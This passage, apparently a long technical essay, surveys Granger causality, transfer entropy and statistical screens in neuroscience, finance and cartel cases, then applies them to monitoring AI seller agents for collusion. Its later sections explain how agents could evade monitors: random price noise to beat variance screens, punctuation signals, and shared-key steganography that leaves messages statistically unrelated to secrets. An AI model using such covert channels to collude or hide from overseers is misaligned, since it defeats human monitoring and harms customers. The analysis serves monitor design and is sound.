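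Similar behaviour can also come from very different wiring. Stetter and colleagues built three networks with the same number of links but different amounts of clustering, adjusted the strength of the connections, and obtained nearly identical patterns of bursts. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a related finding by Kispersky and colleagues. The mechanisms that keep brain circuits working when their properties change considerably also make Granger analysis fail.

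Stetter's method scores neurons one pair at a time, adjusting only for overall activity. Multivariate transfer entropy instead considers several possible sources together. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) combines it with a hierarchy of significance tests to handle large networks.

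### Errors that more data cannot fix

Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed in 2020 that recording every neuron indefinitely doesn't solve most of these problems when the neurons are strongly recurrent, meaning that they influence one another through many loops. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* explains that as recurrence grows, longer chains of connections affect how any two neurons vary together. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that the connections inferred in such networks are biased however much data there is.

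The cause is a mismatch between the process that generates the data and the analyst's statistical model. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls such a mismatch inevitable in the real world. A model with the wrong form cannot fully account for the correlations that indirect paths create, so the leftover correlations appear as connections that don't exist.

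An example with three sellers shows how a mismatch between a test's model and a seller's rule can create a false arrow. Suppose Seller A picks a low, middle or high price at random each round. Seller B raises its price two rounds after A's price was high, and otherwise holds it. Seller C does the same after only one round, except in a random 10 percent of rounds, when it does the opposite. B never looks at C, so a test should draw no arrow from C to B. The log contains all three price series, and a conditional Granger test from C to B includes A's past, but the test still draws the arrow if it uses linear regression. The regression cannot represent B's rule because it assumes that a change from low to middle has the same effect as a change from middle to high. C's past moves help show whether A's price was high, so adding them reduces the squared forecast error by about 28 percent. A longer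 log only makes the false arrow more significant. A test that treated A's three prices as separate categories would predict B perfectly from A and draw no arrow from C.

*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* also finds systematic errors in common procedures for estimating how neurons influence one another. The errors arise when different combinations of parameters fit the data equally well. Choosing carefully which parameters to include before estimating them reduces the errors. Das and Fiete instead propose suppressing the network experimentally with a simple input and measuring its activity while it is far from its usual state, when the bias in the estimates should be smaller.

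### The dispute over Granger strength

In 2017, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger analysis in neuroscience that drew several replies. *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (Stokes and Purdon, 2017) restates the critique's main points, that the usual way of calculating Granger strength has poor statistical properties and that the resulting number leaves out much of what neuroscientists want to explain.

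The statistical problem comes from fitting the restricted and full regressions separately. If Seller B follows Seller A, B's older prices reflect A's earlier ones. The restricted regression leaves A out, so B's distant past helps it predict B's current price, and it may need many more lags than the full regression. Using too few lags biases the estimated strength of A's influence, while adding enough lags to both regressions makes the estimates vary widely.

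*On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues, 2017) repeats Stokes and Purdon's simulation of three series, in which the first influences the second and the second influences the third. Faes and colleagues confirmed both problems. They then fitted only the full model and used it to calculate how large the forecast errors would be without the source's past. The resulting Granger causality estimates were close to the true values, and nearly zero where there was no link. *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2018) reports similar results and notes that researchers had recognised the problem by 2006 and published solutions before Stokes and Purdon's critique appeared. Stokes and Purdon accepted that fitting a single model solves the problem, but added that many analysts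 still fit two.

This flaw is less serious for the F test described earlier. If A has no influence on B, B's equation needs no extra lags when A's past is left out, so the false-positive rate does not change. The flaw instead makes estimates of how strong a real influence is less accurate.

The objection about meaning is harder to settle because both sides agree on the mathematics. Granger strength depends on the sender and on the link between the two series, but not on the receiver's own dynamics. In one simulation, Stokes and Purdon gave the receiver a natural rhythm of 10, 30 or 50 cycles per second, and the measured influence was identical each time. They consider this a serious defect because neuroscientists usually want to know what produces the receiver's activity.

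The same thing can happen in a market. Suppose A's price varies at random and B raises its price by half a cent after each one-cent rise by A. In one market, B then returns to its usual price immediately. In another, B keeps 90 percent of any change in the next round. Granger strength is the same in both, because B's own past predicts whatever it keeps. But in the second market, a rise by A adds ten times as much in total to the prices B's customers pay.

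Faes and colleagues consider this independence reasonable for a measure of what share of the receiver's activity comes from the sender at each frequency. Multiplying that share by the receiver's total activity gives the amount that the sender explains. Barnett and colleagues argue that Granger strength measures information flow and was never meant to describe a mechanism. For mechanisms, they point to dynamic causal modelling, which compares explicit models of how the hidden activity arises. This method can only choose among the few hypotheses that the researcher supplies. David and colleagues also used it on their rats. It correctly identified the cortical source overall, but in two of the six animals the single best model had the striatum as the source.

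Stokes and Purdon reply that people will interpret information flow as mechanism anyway. That is a fair prediction about users, but not a fault in the measure. The calculation problem is solved, but the exchange supports only a limited reading of Granger strength, which can't be used to rank agents by how much harm their influence causes. Barnett and colleagues also list difficulties that better estimation does not remove, including changing behaviour, nonlinear links, outside influences, noise and slow sampling, all of which can occur in an interaction log.

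### Two brains at once

In a hyperscanning study, researchers record the brain activity of two or more people at the same time, often while they play a game or make music together. If the recordings become more closely linked during the interaction, the researchers may conclude that the brains are coupled. This resembles the monitor's problem because the brains are separate, and any real influence between them has to pass through an observable channel such as speech or movement.

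Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, tested the methods on people who had never interacted. Ten adults each looked at a series of faces, alone and at different times, while 28 scalp electrodes recorded their brain waves (EEG). Burgess then analysed all 45 possible pairs of recordings as if the two people had been in the room together. Each pair had 784 possible links between an electrode on one head and an electrode on the other.

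The most widely used measure of synchrony in such studies was the phase-locking value. If $\phi_t$ and $\psi_t$ are the positions of two waves in their cycles at time $t$, the value over $T$ time points is

$$\text{PLV} = \left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{i(\phi_t-\psi_t)}\right|$$

It equals 1 when the gap between the waves never changes and is near 0 when the gap takes all values equally often. By this measure, 145 of the 784 links in one frequency band became significantly stronger after a face appeared, even with a correction for the number of links tested, but none of those links could be real.

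A shared stimulus was only part of the explanation. Burgess also compared participants resting with their eyes open and with their eyes closed, with nothing to look at in either condition. Closing the eyes significantly strengthened 170 links in the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second). In most people, alpha waves become more regular when the eyes close. Two regular waves of similar frequency keep a nearly constant gap for a while even if they are unconnected, as two clocks do, so their phase-locking value rises.

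Because these similarities between the recordings are real, a stricter significance test would not remove the problem. Burgess recommends measuring whether departures from each rhythm go together, and the circular correlation coefficient is suitable for this. If Agent A posts a report every hour on the hour and Agent B posts one at ten past, the constant gap gives a phase-locking value of 1, but each agent may simply be following its own schedule. If B is late whenever A is late, that is better evidence of a link, though a slow server could have delayed both. In Burgess's data, circular correlation found only a few false links, most of them weak. A directed measure based on the same kind of regression as the Granger test also found few, but several of them pointed to the same electrode.

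Burgess also recommends comparing conditions that match in everything, including what people see and how they move, except the interaction itself. This is a better safeguard than changing the measure, but it is hard to do when people interact naturally. Talking to someone may also make a person more alert, which could change the brain's rhythms without any coupling.

Later work has refined these controls. *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies* (Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) shows that common analysis choices can change the result, and introduces a more reliable way to calculate circular correlation. A team that chose among these settings after seeing the data might therefore find coupling where another team would not. *A practical guide to EEG hyperscanning in joint action research* advises researchers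 to consider before they start whether recording two brains can answer their question.

Many studies report stronger synchrony when people cooperate or know each other well. *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* says that meta-analyses support this finding, but that the main challenge is interpreting it, because two people's brain activity can align while their emotions differ.

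### When the direction was right

The directed tests gave mostly correct arrows in two of these cases, the corrected rat scans and the simulations in the Stokes and Purdon dispute. The simulations met every condition the method requires, since the analysis included all three series, the links were linear, and the sampling was fast enough to capture the delays. In the rats, David and colleagues had to reconstruct the order of events before the test could use it. The slow spread of the seizures also helped, as they took about 1.5 seconds to reach the other regions. Individual spikes reached the thalamus only 5.5 milliseconds after the cortical source, too quickly for a scanner that takes seconds to produce an image.

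Interaction logs have an advantage here because software can record events to the millisecond, without the blurring that blood flow causes. However, the timestamp has to mark when an agent received or sent a message, not when a server recorded it. An agent may also read a message long before acting on it, and that delay can differ between agents as much as blood flow differs between brain regions.

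Electrode recordings and a toxin experiment added to the evidence from Granger tests about the source of the seizures. The electrodes showed where each spike began, and David and colleagues cite then-unpublished work in which a toxin that blocks nerve signals, applied to that part of the cortex, stopped the seizures. A researcher with only the raw scans would have had little reason to doubt the false arrow from the striatum to the cortical source, because it had the lowest p-value of any arrow in the Granger analysis, below 0.001.

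## What these tests have achieved in finance and cartel detection

Directed-influence tests suit financial data better than they suit brain scans, because exchanges record prices as numbers with exact times. Researchers have used the tests to find which market moves first and to measure how closely financial institutions are linked. Proving that traders or sellers colluded is a different task, and the one most like monitoring AI agents. The best-known evidence of collusion came from simpler patterns in prices and bids, and investigators usually needed recordings, documents or witnesses to explain those patterns.

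### Which market moves first

The Dow Jones and the DAX are leading share indices in the US and Germany. Marschinski and Kantz (2002), in *Analysing the information flow between financial time series*, tested whether one helps to predict the other from minute to minute. The ordinary estimate of transfer entropy was almost no use, because the expected effect was small and a limited sample produces positive scores by chance. Their correction, *effective transfer entropy*, subtracts the score that remains after shuffling the source series:

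$$ET_{A \to B} = T_{A \to B} - T_{A_{\text{shuffled}} \to B}$$

The shuffled score shows how much of the raw score comes from the shortage of data. If the raw score is 0.05 bits and the shuffled score averages 0.03, the corrected score is 0.02 bits. Like other bias corrections, this one doesn't remove random scatter, so the remaining 0.02 bits could still be due to chance.

With this correction, Marschinski and Kantz confirmed that information passed between the two indices on a one-minute timescale, and the results reflected the indices' different economic weights. They also found signs that the link was nonlinear, which a linear Granger test could have missed.

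None of this shows that traders in one market were reacting to the other. Both indices respond to the same announcements, possibly at different speeds. An index is usually calculated from the latest trade in each of its shares, so if some shares trade rarely, part of its reaction is delayed. Daily closing prices have a cruder version of this problem. News that breaks on Monday after Tokyo has closed moves New York on Monday and Tokyo on Tuesday, so New York appears to lead even if traders in Tokyo respond only to the news.

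### Counting links before and during a crisis

Regulators care about links between financial institutions because losses at one can spread to the rest, a danger known as systemic risk. Billio, Getmansky and colleagues (2011), in *Econometric Measures of Connectedness and Systemic Risk*, tried to measure this risk with Granger tests on monthly returns from 1994 to 2008. They took the 25 largest institutions in each of four groups (hedge funds, banks, brokers and insurers) and tested all 9,900 ordered pairs in a 36-month window, then moved the window forward one month at a time and repeated the tests, for 145 windows in all. Before testing, they divided each return by an estimate of its current volatility so that turbulent months would not dominate.

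In an efficient market they should have found almost nothing, since last month's return on a bank's shares should not help to predict this month's return on an insurer's. These are the links that were significant at the 5 percent level:

| Window | Significant links | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 583 | 5.9% |
| 1996–1998, including the collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 856 | 8.6% |
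| 1999–2001 | 520 | 5.3% |
| 2002–2004 | 611 | 6.2% |
| 2006–2008, including the financial crisis | 1,244 | 12.6% |

When Billio and colleagues simulated 100 unconnected institutions, about 5.2 percent of pairs passed the test, or roughly 515 links. The share exceeded 5.5 percent in only one simulation in twenty. The increases around both crises are therefore much too large to be chance, but many of the individual links are probably false. Chance would explain nearly nine in ten of the links in 1994–1996 and about two in five in 2006–2008. *A High-dimensional Approach to Measure Connectivity in the Financial Sector* (2024) makes the same criticism of networks built one pair at a time, and instead fits a single model to all the institutions.

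The count was also a poor early warning. The window with 1,244 links ends in December 2008, three months after Lehman Brothers failed. The window from July 2004 to June 2007, the last one before the crisis, had no more links than chance could produce. Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015) compared 19 measures of systemic risk in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy* and found that the count of Granger links tended to lag the others. They suggest treating it as a sign of a shock already under way. No single measure predicted economic downturns in every test they ran, though the volatility of financial firms' shares came closest. An index that combined the measures did better.

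A long window also blurs the timing, because one extreme month stays in the data for three years. *Measuring interconnectedness between financial institutions with Bayesian time-varying vector autoregressions* (Geraci and Gnabo, 2015) instead lets the strength of each link change gradually. In simulations, this worked better than Granger tests on rolling windows. Anyone monitoring AI agents faces the same choice whenever the agents' behaviour drifts.

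The links weakly predicted which institutions would lose the most in the crisis. Billio and colleagues used pre-crisis data to rank institutions by their outgoing links, meaning how many other institutions their returns predicted. They compared this with a ranking by largest loss between July 2007 and December 2008. Institutions with more outgoing links tended to lose more, while incoming links made no difference. In the two windows they tried, the coefficients on outgoing links were 0.23 and 0.25, so these links explained about 5 or 6 percent of the variation in the loss ranking.

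They also listed the 20 institutions with the most outgoing links to other sectors, and seven of them were among the 20 with the largest losses. By chance, the two lists would share four institutions on average, and seven or more about 6 percent of the time. A ranking that also used each institution's debt and its exposure to movements shared by the whole group raised the overlap to 12. But its weights came from a regression on the same losses, so this is not a fair test of prediction.

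In 2006–2008, 142 of the 625 possible links from banks to hedge funds were significant, compared with 31 in the other direction, which is about what chance would produce. There are two plausible explanations for this difference. Billio and colleagues suggest that banks affect other institutions by lending to them. But hedge funds often own assets that rarely trade, so their reported values may lag the market. If bad news reaches bank shares this month and hedge fund valuations next month, banks will seem to influence the funds even if they do not.

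Billio and colleagues removed each institution's response to the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, to allow for common news, and found much the same network. Their main results also held after they adjusted for inflation, industrial production and other common factors. These checks make it less likely that a simple common driver explains the network. But removing the response to the current month's index does not remove responses that arrive a month late, and those can create a false direction of influence.

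### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers (market makers) on the NASDAQ stock market quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, a cost to investors and income for dealers. Dealers could quote in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded shares and found that in 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more.

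A dealer's avoidance of odd eighths is easy to see once someone looks for it. If quotes were equally likely to fall on odd and even eighths, twenty even ones in a row would occur about once in a million times. But a Granger test or transfer entropy would probably have missed the pattern, because when every quote is even, knowing that one dealer's last quote was even doesn't help predict another's. These tests fail on a constant price for the same reason. Christie and Schultz instead compared the quotes with what they would expect from competing dealers.

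That comparison depends on the right expectation. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other known influences on spreads did not explain the missing fractions. Godek, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, instead attributed them to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price anyone quotes. A dealer who offers a better price then wins little extra business, so spreads can stay wide without an agreement. Dealers with wide spreads have little use for odd eighths. Godek found that the economic characteristics of the shares explained which fractions dealers used.

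Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings in late May 1994, and dealers in several major shares suddenly began to use odd eighths. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together. That they moved together is weak evidence of collusion, because they could all read the same newspapers. The speed of the change is stronger evidence, because a news report does not change overnight how brokers route orders, so preference trading alone would not explain the switch. But dealers might also have dropped an innocent habit once it looked suspicious.

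Investigators settled much of this with evidence from outside the quote data. Staff at the SEC, the US stock market regulator, spent more than eighteen months reviewing thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and took testimony from dozens of people (SEC, 1996). Several traders testified that senior colleagues had trained them to follow the pricing convention, which they regarded as the "professional" way to trade. The SEC concluded that market makers had widely followed the convention.

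In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Justice Department alleged that 24 firms and others had followed the convention and also enforced it. Enforcement is hard to explain as a habit that each dealer happened to share. The department filed a proposed settlement with its complaint, so no trial tested whether the quotes alone would have been enough to prove coordination.

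### Codes, steady prices and petrol stations

Other evidence of collusion has depended on knowing which feature to examine. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied a US auction of mobile phone licences in 1996 and 1997, in which bidders could see one another's bids. US West and McLeod were competing for the licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning. The last three digits of each bid matched Rochester's market number. McLeod understood the threat and stopped bidding in Rochester.

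Cramton and Schwartz found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, but those bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum on sale and paid significantly less for it. Rounding the bids to the nearest thousand would have deleted the code, which was in the last three digits. Searching those digits for any market number would also have worked poorly, because with 493 markets, random three-digit endings would match one about half the time. The ending 378 was convincing because it matched the number of the one market these two bidders were fighting over. The regulator later made such codes harder to send by having bidders choose from preset amounts.

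Economists use the word *screen* for a statistical test that searches market data for signs of a conspiracy. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari describe two main kinds in *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications*. One looks for events that would be improbable unless firms had coordinated, such as the missing odd eighths. The other compares the suspect market with a control group. For example, in the 1980s, organised crime rigged bids for concrete contracts above $2 million in New York City, where concrete cost 70 percent more than in other US cities. New York is expensive in general, but few other prices there were that far above the rest of the country.

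The variance screen flags prices that are unusually steady. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues developed it after finding that prices became much more variable when one bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. They then searched 1996–2002 prices at petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, for areas of low variation and found none. This is weak evidence against collusion in Louisville, but it is little help in judging how well the screen works, because nobody knew independently whether any stations were colluding.

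In a presentation on the same work, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues say a good screen should rarely flag innocent firms, rarely miss guilty ones, be easy to apply, and be costly to avoid even for firms that know about it. A variance screen may fail the last requirement when the sellers are AI agents. Two sellers trying to hold their prices near 1.90 could each add a few random cents every round, which would cost them little and make their prices look normal.

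Petrol markets have provided some of the most detailed evidence because researchers can observe each station's prices. Clark and Houde (2014), in *The Effect of Explicit Communication on Pricing*, studied a cartel in Québec that collapsed after Canada's Competition Bureau announced an investigation. Margins then fell by 30 percent in the markets under investigation and by 15 percent in others where prices had followed similar cycles. Clark and Houde could split the data at the date of the announcement, but a monitor searching for an unknown cartel has no such date. The smaller fall elsewhere could mean that those stations had been colluding too, or that they became more cautious when they heard about the case.

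Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to declare the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. In a 2019 paper, David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos analysed 15 years of these prices. Over about three years, the largest chain, BP, used its own price changes to teach its rivals a pattern of a large increase every Thursday and small, regular cuts on the other days. The rivals gradually adopted the pattern, and margins rose.

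A directed test could help in a case like this while the pattern was forming, because BP moved first and others followed. Once every station kept to the same weekly routine, the test would probably detect weaker links from BP to the others.

In a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues investigated whether pricing software had a similar effect in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017. They did not know which petrol stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in measures such as how often a station adjusted its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that appeared to have adopted the software earned higher margins, but only if they had local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

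This comparison suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only estimated demand better should have helped isolated stations too. The study used response speed, which a directed test would also measure, only to identify which stations had adopted the software. Its evidence about competition came from comparing margins between markets. The study did not establish that the stations had an agreement, and its results can be explained without one.

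None of these findings came from a Granger test or transfer entropy, and neither method seems to have supplied the decisive evidence in any well-known prosecution for collusion or market manipulation. Competition authorities encounter Granger tests mostly when defining markets.

### Why a pattern is not proof

The main US law against price-fixing prohibits agreements between firms. High prices, or prices that move together, do not violate it on their own. Oxera points out that tacit collusion, which is not illegal in itself, can produce the same patterns as an explicit cartel. Innocent changes, such as a new technology or a competitor leaving the market, can also produce them. Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* therefore defines the target of a search as collusion that authorities could prosecute, which is largely explicit collusion. It warns against simply looking for industries with high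 margins.

Two Supreme Court decisions limit how far a US case can proceed on parallel behaviour alone. *Matsushita*, from 1986, requires evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. *Twombly*, from 2007, allows judges to dismiss a lawsuit at the start if it describes parallel conduct without facts that suggest an agreement. Plaintiffs usually cite "plus factors", circumstances that make independent decisions less plausible, such as a price rise that would have lost money for any firm that made it alone.

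An economist's testimony must also be reliable enough for a court to hear it. *Economic Evidence on the Existence of Collusion* (Werden, 2004) traces the current standard to three Supreme Court decisions between 1993 and 1999, beginning with *Daubert*. Among other things, judges may ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. An economist presenting Granger-causality links between AI sellers would find it hard to say how often the method is wrong, because its false-positive rate varies so much with the data.

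Competition agencies take a similar view of screens. The US Justice Department's guide for purchasing officials lists warning signs, such as identical bids, but says they are not proof of collusion. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari compare a screen to a casino supervisor who sees an improbable run of luck. The supervisor may not be able to prove cheating but would be wise to watch the table closely.

As with tests on every pair of agents, most of a screen's alarms can be false when the target is rare. If one market in a hundred contains a cartel, and a screen catches 80 percent of cartels with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, only about 14 percent of the markets it flags will contain one. A flag is therefore far too weak to justify a fine, but it is useful for deciding where to send investigators, because a flagged market is about fourteen times as likely to contain a cartel as one picked at random.

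Agencies have often learned of cartels without using a screen. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari explain that US and European authorities have historically relied on leniency programmes, which reduce or waive penalties for cartel members who confess. *Detecting Cartels* (2005) gives two examples from the chemicals industry. Clariant found evidence of a cartel in a business it had bought from Hoechst and told the authorities. An employee of Archer Daniels Midland became an informant on the lysine cartel in exchange for immunity, and the FBI filmed the conspirators' meetings.

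Screens still have a recognised role after an investigation or lawsuit begins. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari describe how plaintiffs can use them to oppose dismissal after *Twombly* and to estimate damages, and how companies can use them to decide whether to apply for leniency. A screen may therefore help plaintiffs obtain evidence of collusion from company files, even when its results are not enough to prove collusion.

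The operator of a market for AI agents can look more closely at two sellers without meeting a court's standard, but it would need records to examine. The nearest equivalents of NASDAQ's tapes are the sellers' prompts, private messages and written reasoning. Before the agents began to trade, the operator would have to require their owners to keep these records and hand them over after an alarm.

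## Hidden messages and the limits of passive tests

A market operator with access to the sellers' private messages could search them for open agreements, but text that hides a message by steganography looks ordinary. The operator can still test whether a seller's messages differ statistically from an honest seller's. How well this works depends on how much the two sets of messages differ, how many messages there are, and whether the log contains the variables that would reveal a link.

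### Telling hidden messages from innocent ones

The standard version of this problem involves two prisoners who want to plan an escape while a warden reads every letter between them. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test, in work first presented in 1998. Under the null hypothesis, a letter comes from the distribution of innocent letters, $P_C$. Under the alternative, it comes from the distribution of letters with hidden messages, $P_S$. The *relative entropy* between the two measures how easy they are to tell apart:

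$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The relative entropy is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a system $\varepsilon$-secure if its relative entropy is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Against a perfectly secure system, a warden does no better by reading the letters than by guessing. The warden may know exactly how the system works, but not the secret key the prisoners share.

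Processing the messages cannot increase the relative entropy, so a monitor that reduces each post to its topics can lose evidence but cannot gain any.

A ban on false accusations is also costly. If the relative entropy is 0.01 nats per message, a monitor that must never accuse an honest sender will miss at least 99 percent of hidden messages when it judges them one at a time. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

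### How many messages a monitor needs

Evidence accumulates over many messages. Suppose the messages are independent and the monitor fixes the share of guilty senders it is willing to miss. By a result called Stein's lemma, the false-positive rate of the best possible test then falls roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of messages. (For false positives, $D$ is the relative entropy with the two distributions swapped, which is usually similar when both values are small.) At 0.01 nats per message, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand requires about

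$$n \approx \frac{\ln 1000}{0.01} \approx 691$$

messages. This is a rough guide because the lemma describes very long logs and leaves out the effect of the chosen miss rate.

In the full-stop code, suppose Seller A ends half of its posts with a full stop when it is honest and 57 percent when it is secretly signalling. The relative entropy is then only about 0.01 nats in either direction. With 700 posts, a monitor that allows one false alarm in a thousand would raise an alarm at 392 or more full stops, and it would catch the signalling about 72 percent of the time. Catching it 90 percent of the time would take about 970 posts. In a log of 300 rounds with one post each, the detection rate would be only about 22 percent. If signalling raised the share of full stops only to 53.5 percent, the monitor would need about four times as many posts for the same detection rate, because relative entropy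 falls with the square of the difference.

### What counts as innocent

These calculations assume that the monitor knows the innocent distribution. If the owner switches Seller A to a model that naturally ends 57 percent of its posts with a full stop, the same test on 700 posts will flag an honest seller 72 percent of the time. Cachin allows innocent messages to depend on outside events such as the news, but only if everyone knows about those events. For AI sellers, the monitor would need to know how each model writes with each prompt and in each market situation.

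*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement is circular for the written reasoning of LLMs, because collecting innocent examples requires already being able to recognise the ones with hidden content. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models and training methods that examples from one model may be a poor guide to another.

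Cachin was cautious about the model for a similar reason. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret key as long as the message, looks like random characters. It is perfectly secure in the model if innocent messages are also random characters, but Cachin noted that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". The value of a security proof therefore depends on how accurately it describes ordinary messages.

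### Timing channels in computer networks

Passive tests can work very well when innocent traffic is plentiful and easy to measure. A covert timing channel carries information in the delays between network packets, the small units in which computers send data, without changing their contents. *Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) tested detectors on three such channels. Each test used 100 samples of 2,000 packets, with thresholds set on known legitimate traffic to give a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

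Their entropy test sorts the delays into 65,536 bins, with the edges placed so that a legitimate delay is equally likely to fall into any bin. Legitimate traffic therefore has high entropy. A channel that slightly alters many delays spreads them less evenly over the bins, which lowers the entropy.

The other test, corrected conditional entropy, uses only five bins and measures how well earlier delays predict the next one. A second term corrects for long patterns that look predictable only because they occur once:

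$$\text{CCE}(m) = H(x_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_{m-1}) + u_m H(x_1)$$

Here $m$ is the pattern length and $u_m$ is the share of patterns of that length that occur only once. The final score is the lowest value over all lengths. Legitimate web traffic averaged 1.96 bits because its delays are partly predictable. Two of the channels destroyed that predictability and averaged about 2.22 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32.

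| Channel | What it changed | Entropy test | Corrected conditional entropy | Better of two older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCTC | The delays and their order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRCTC | Only the order | 2% | 100% | 4% |
| JitterBug | The delays, by at most 20 milliseconds | 100% | 4% | 2% |

The two entropy tests together detected every sample from all three channels, though running both could raise the false-positive rate to 2 percent. With 100 samples, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97 percent. The printed threshold for the entropy test on JitterBug must be an error, since most legitimate traffic would trigger it. But the scores averaged 9.4 with JitterBug and 19.4 without it, far enough apart that a suitable threshold could separate them.

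AI agents would be harder to monitor this way. Gianvecchio and Wang could learn what was normal from 10 million legitimate packets of each type of traffic, while a market of 300 rounds gives about 300 delays per seller. An LLM's response time also depends on the length of its answer and how busy the provider's servers are. Even a correct alarm would show only that the timing was unusual, and the monitor would still have to find out whether another agent was reacting to it.

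Neither entropy test alone caught all three channels, so it makes sense to combine several kinds of evidence. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for AI agents that would combine measures of dependence, wording, timing and tool use. The numbers in the paper's results tables are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

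### A key outside the log

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that theory also permits hidden channels that no monitor with realistic computing power could detect from the messages alone. A directed-influence test that compares messages with actions can fail too if the agents share a key that is not in the log.

Suppose Seller A is short of stock in a random half of rounds, and nobody outside A's firm is supposed to know when. A's post contains a hidden bit that depends on both its stock and a fresh, random key bit, combined by the XOR rule. Seller B has the key, so it can work out A's stock, and it raises its price whenever A is short. The monitor has somehow identified the hidden bit but does not have the key:

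| What the monitor compares | Information per round |
|---|---|
| A's hidden bit and B's price move | 0 bits |
| A's stock and A's hidden bit | 0 bits |
| A's hidden bit and B's price move, given the key | 1 bit |
| A's stock and B's price move | 1 bit |

The transfer entropy from A's messages to B's actions is zero, even if the monitor includes the post from the same round. Yet A's private information predicts B's action perfectly. This is the three-series example of James and colleagues with one source missing from the log. It is also an example of what Claude Shannon called perfect secrecy, which *Approaching Shannon's One-Time Pad* (2023) defines as $H(M) = H(M \mid X)$, meaning that seeing the signal $X$ does not reduce an eavesdropper's uncertainty about the secret $M$.

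The zero in the top row depends on the sellers using a fresh key bit each round. If they reused one key bit in every round, the hidden bit and B's move would either always match or always differ, and the score would be 1 bit.

The key also does not hide coordination between the sellers' actions. If A raised its price whenever it was short of stock, the two sellers' price moves would share 1 bit of information per round, and a test comparing moves in the same round would detect this. A monitor should therefore compare the agents' actions with each other, as well as with the messages.

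### What the log has to contain

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) examines what a passive audit can prove without the sender's private information. In its example, one agent reads an incident record and writes a message, which another agent uses to send the incident to one of 16 destinations. The record also contains private details that the task does not require.

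In one proof, the auditor has unusually good information, including the exact joint distribution of correct destinations, messages and actions. Two senders can still match this distribution exactly while one reveals nothing about a private bit and the other reveals it completely, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The audit can determine how much a sender leaks only if, for each destination, either the remaining private details or the authorised message is always the same. Free-text messages will rarely meet that condition.

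The auditor lacks a trusted record of the private information behind each message. An auditor who also saw the true private bit could tell these two senders apart 75 percent of the time from one message and more than 99.9 percent of the time from ten independent ones.

This record still isn't enough if sender and receiver share a key, because the message is then statistically unrelated to the private bit. In the stock example, the monitor can find the link by comparing A's private information with B's actions, but only because B acts on what it learns. If B stored the information and used it after the log ended, neither its messages nor its actions in the log would reveal the leak.

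Besides messages, actions and times, the log must therefore include each sender's private information at the time of each message, recorded by a system that the agent doesn't control. It must also include everything each agent received, including prompts, stored memory and shared files, because these may contain a key to hidden messages or an innocent common cause of the agents' behavior. For example, if A has a shortage, its disappointed customers may go to B, and B may raise its price in response. A's shortage would then predict B's price without any hidden message. B's sales record would help the monitor rule this out.

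Collecting all this gives an auditor the private record behind every message, which is the information the system was supposed to protect. If competing firms own the agents, they would probably accept such an audit only from an independent body.

### Comparing a receiver with a monitor

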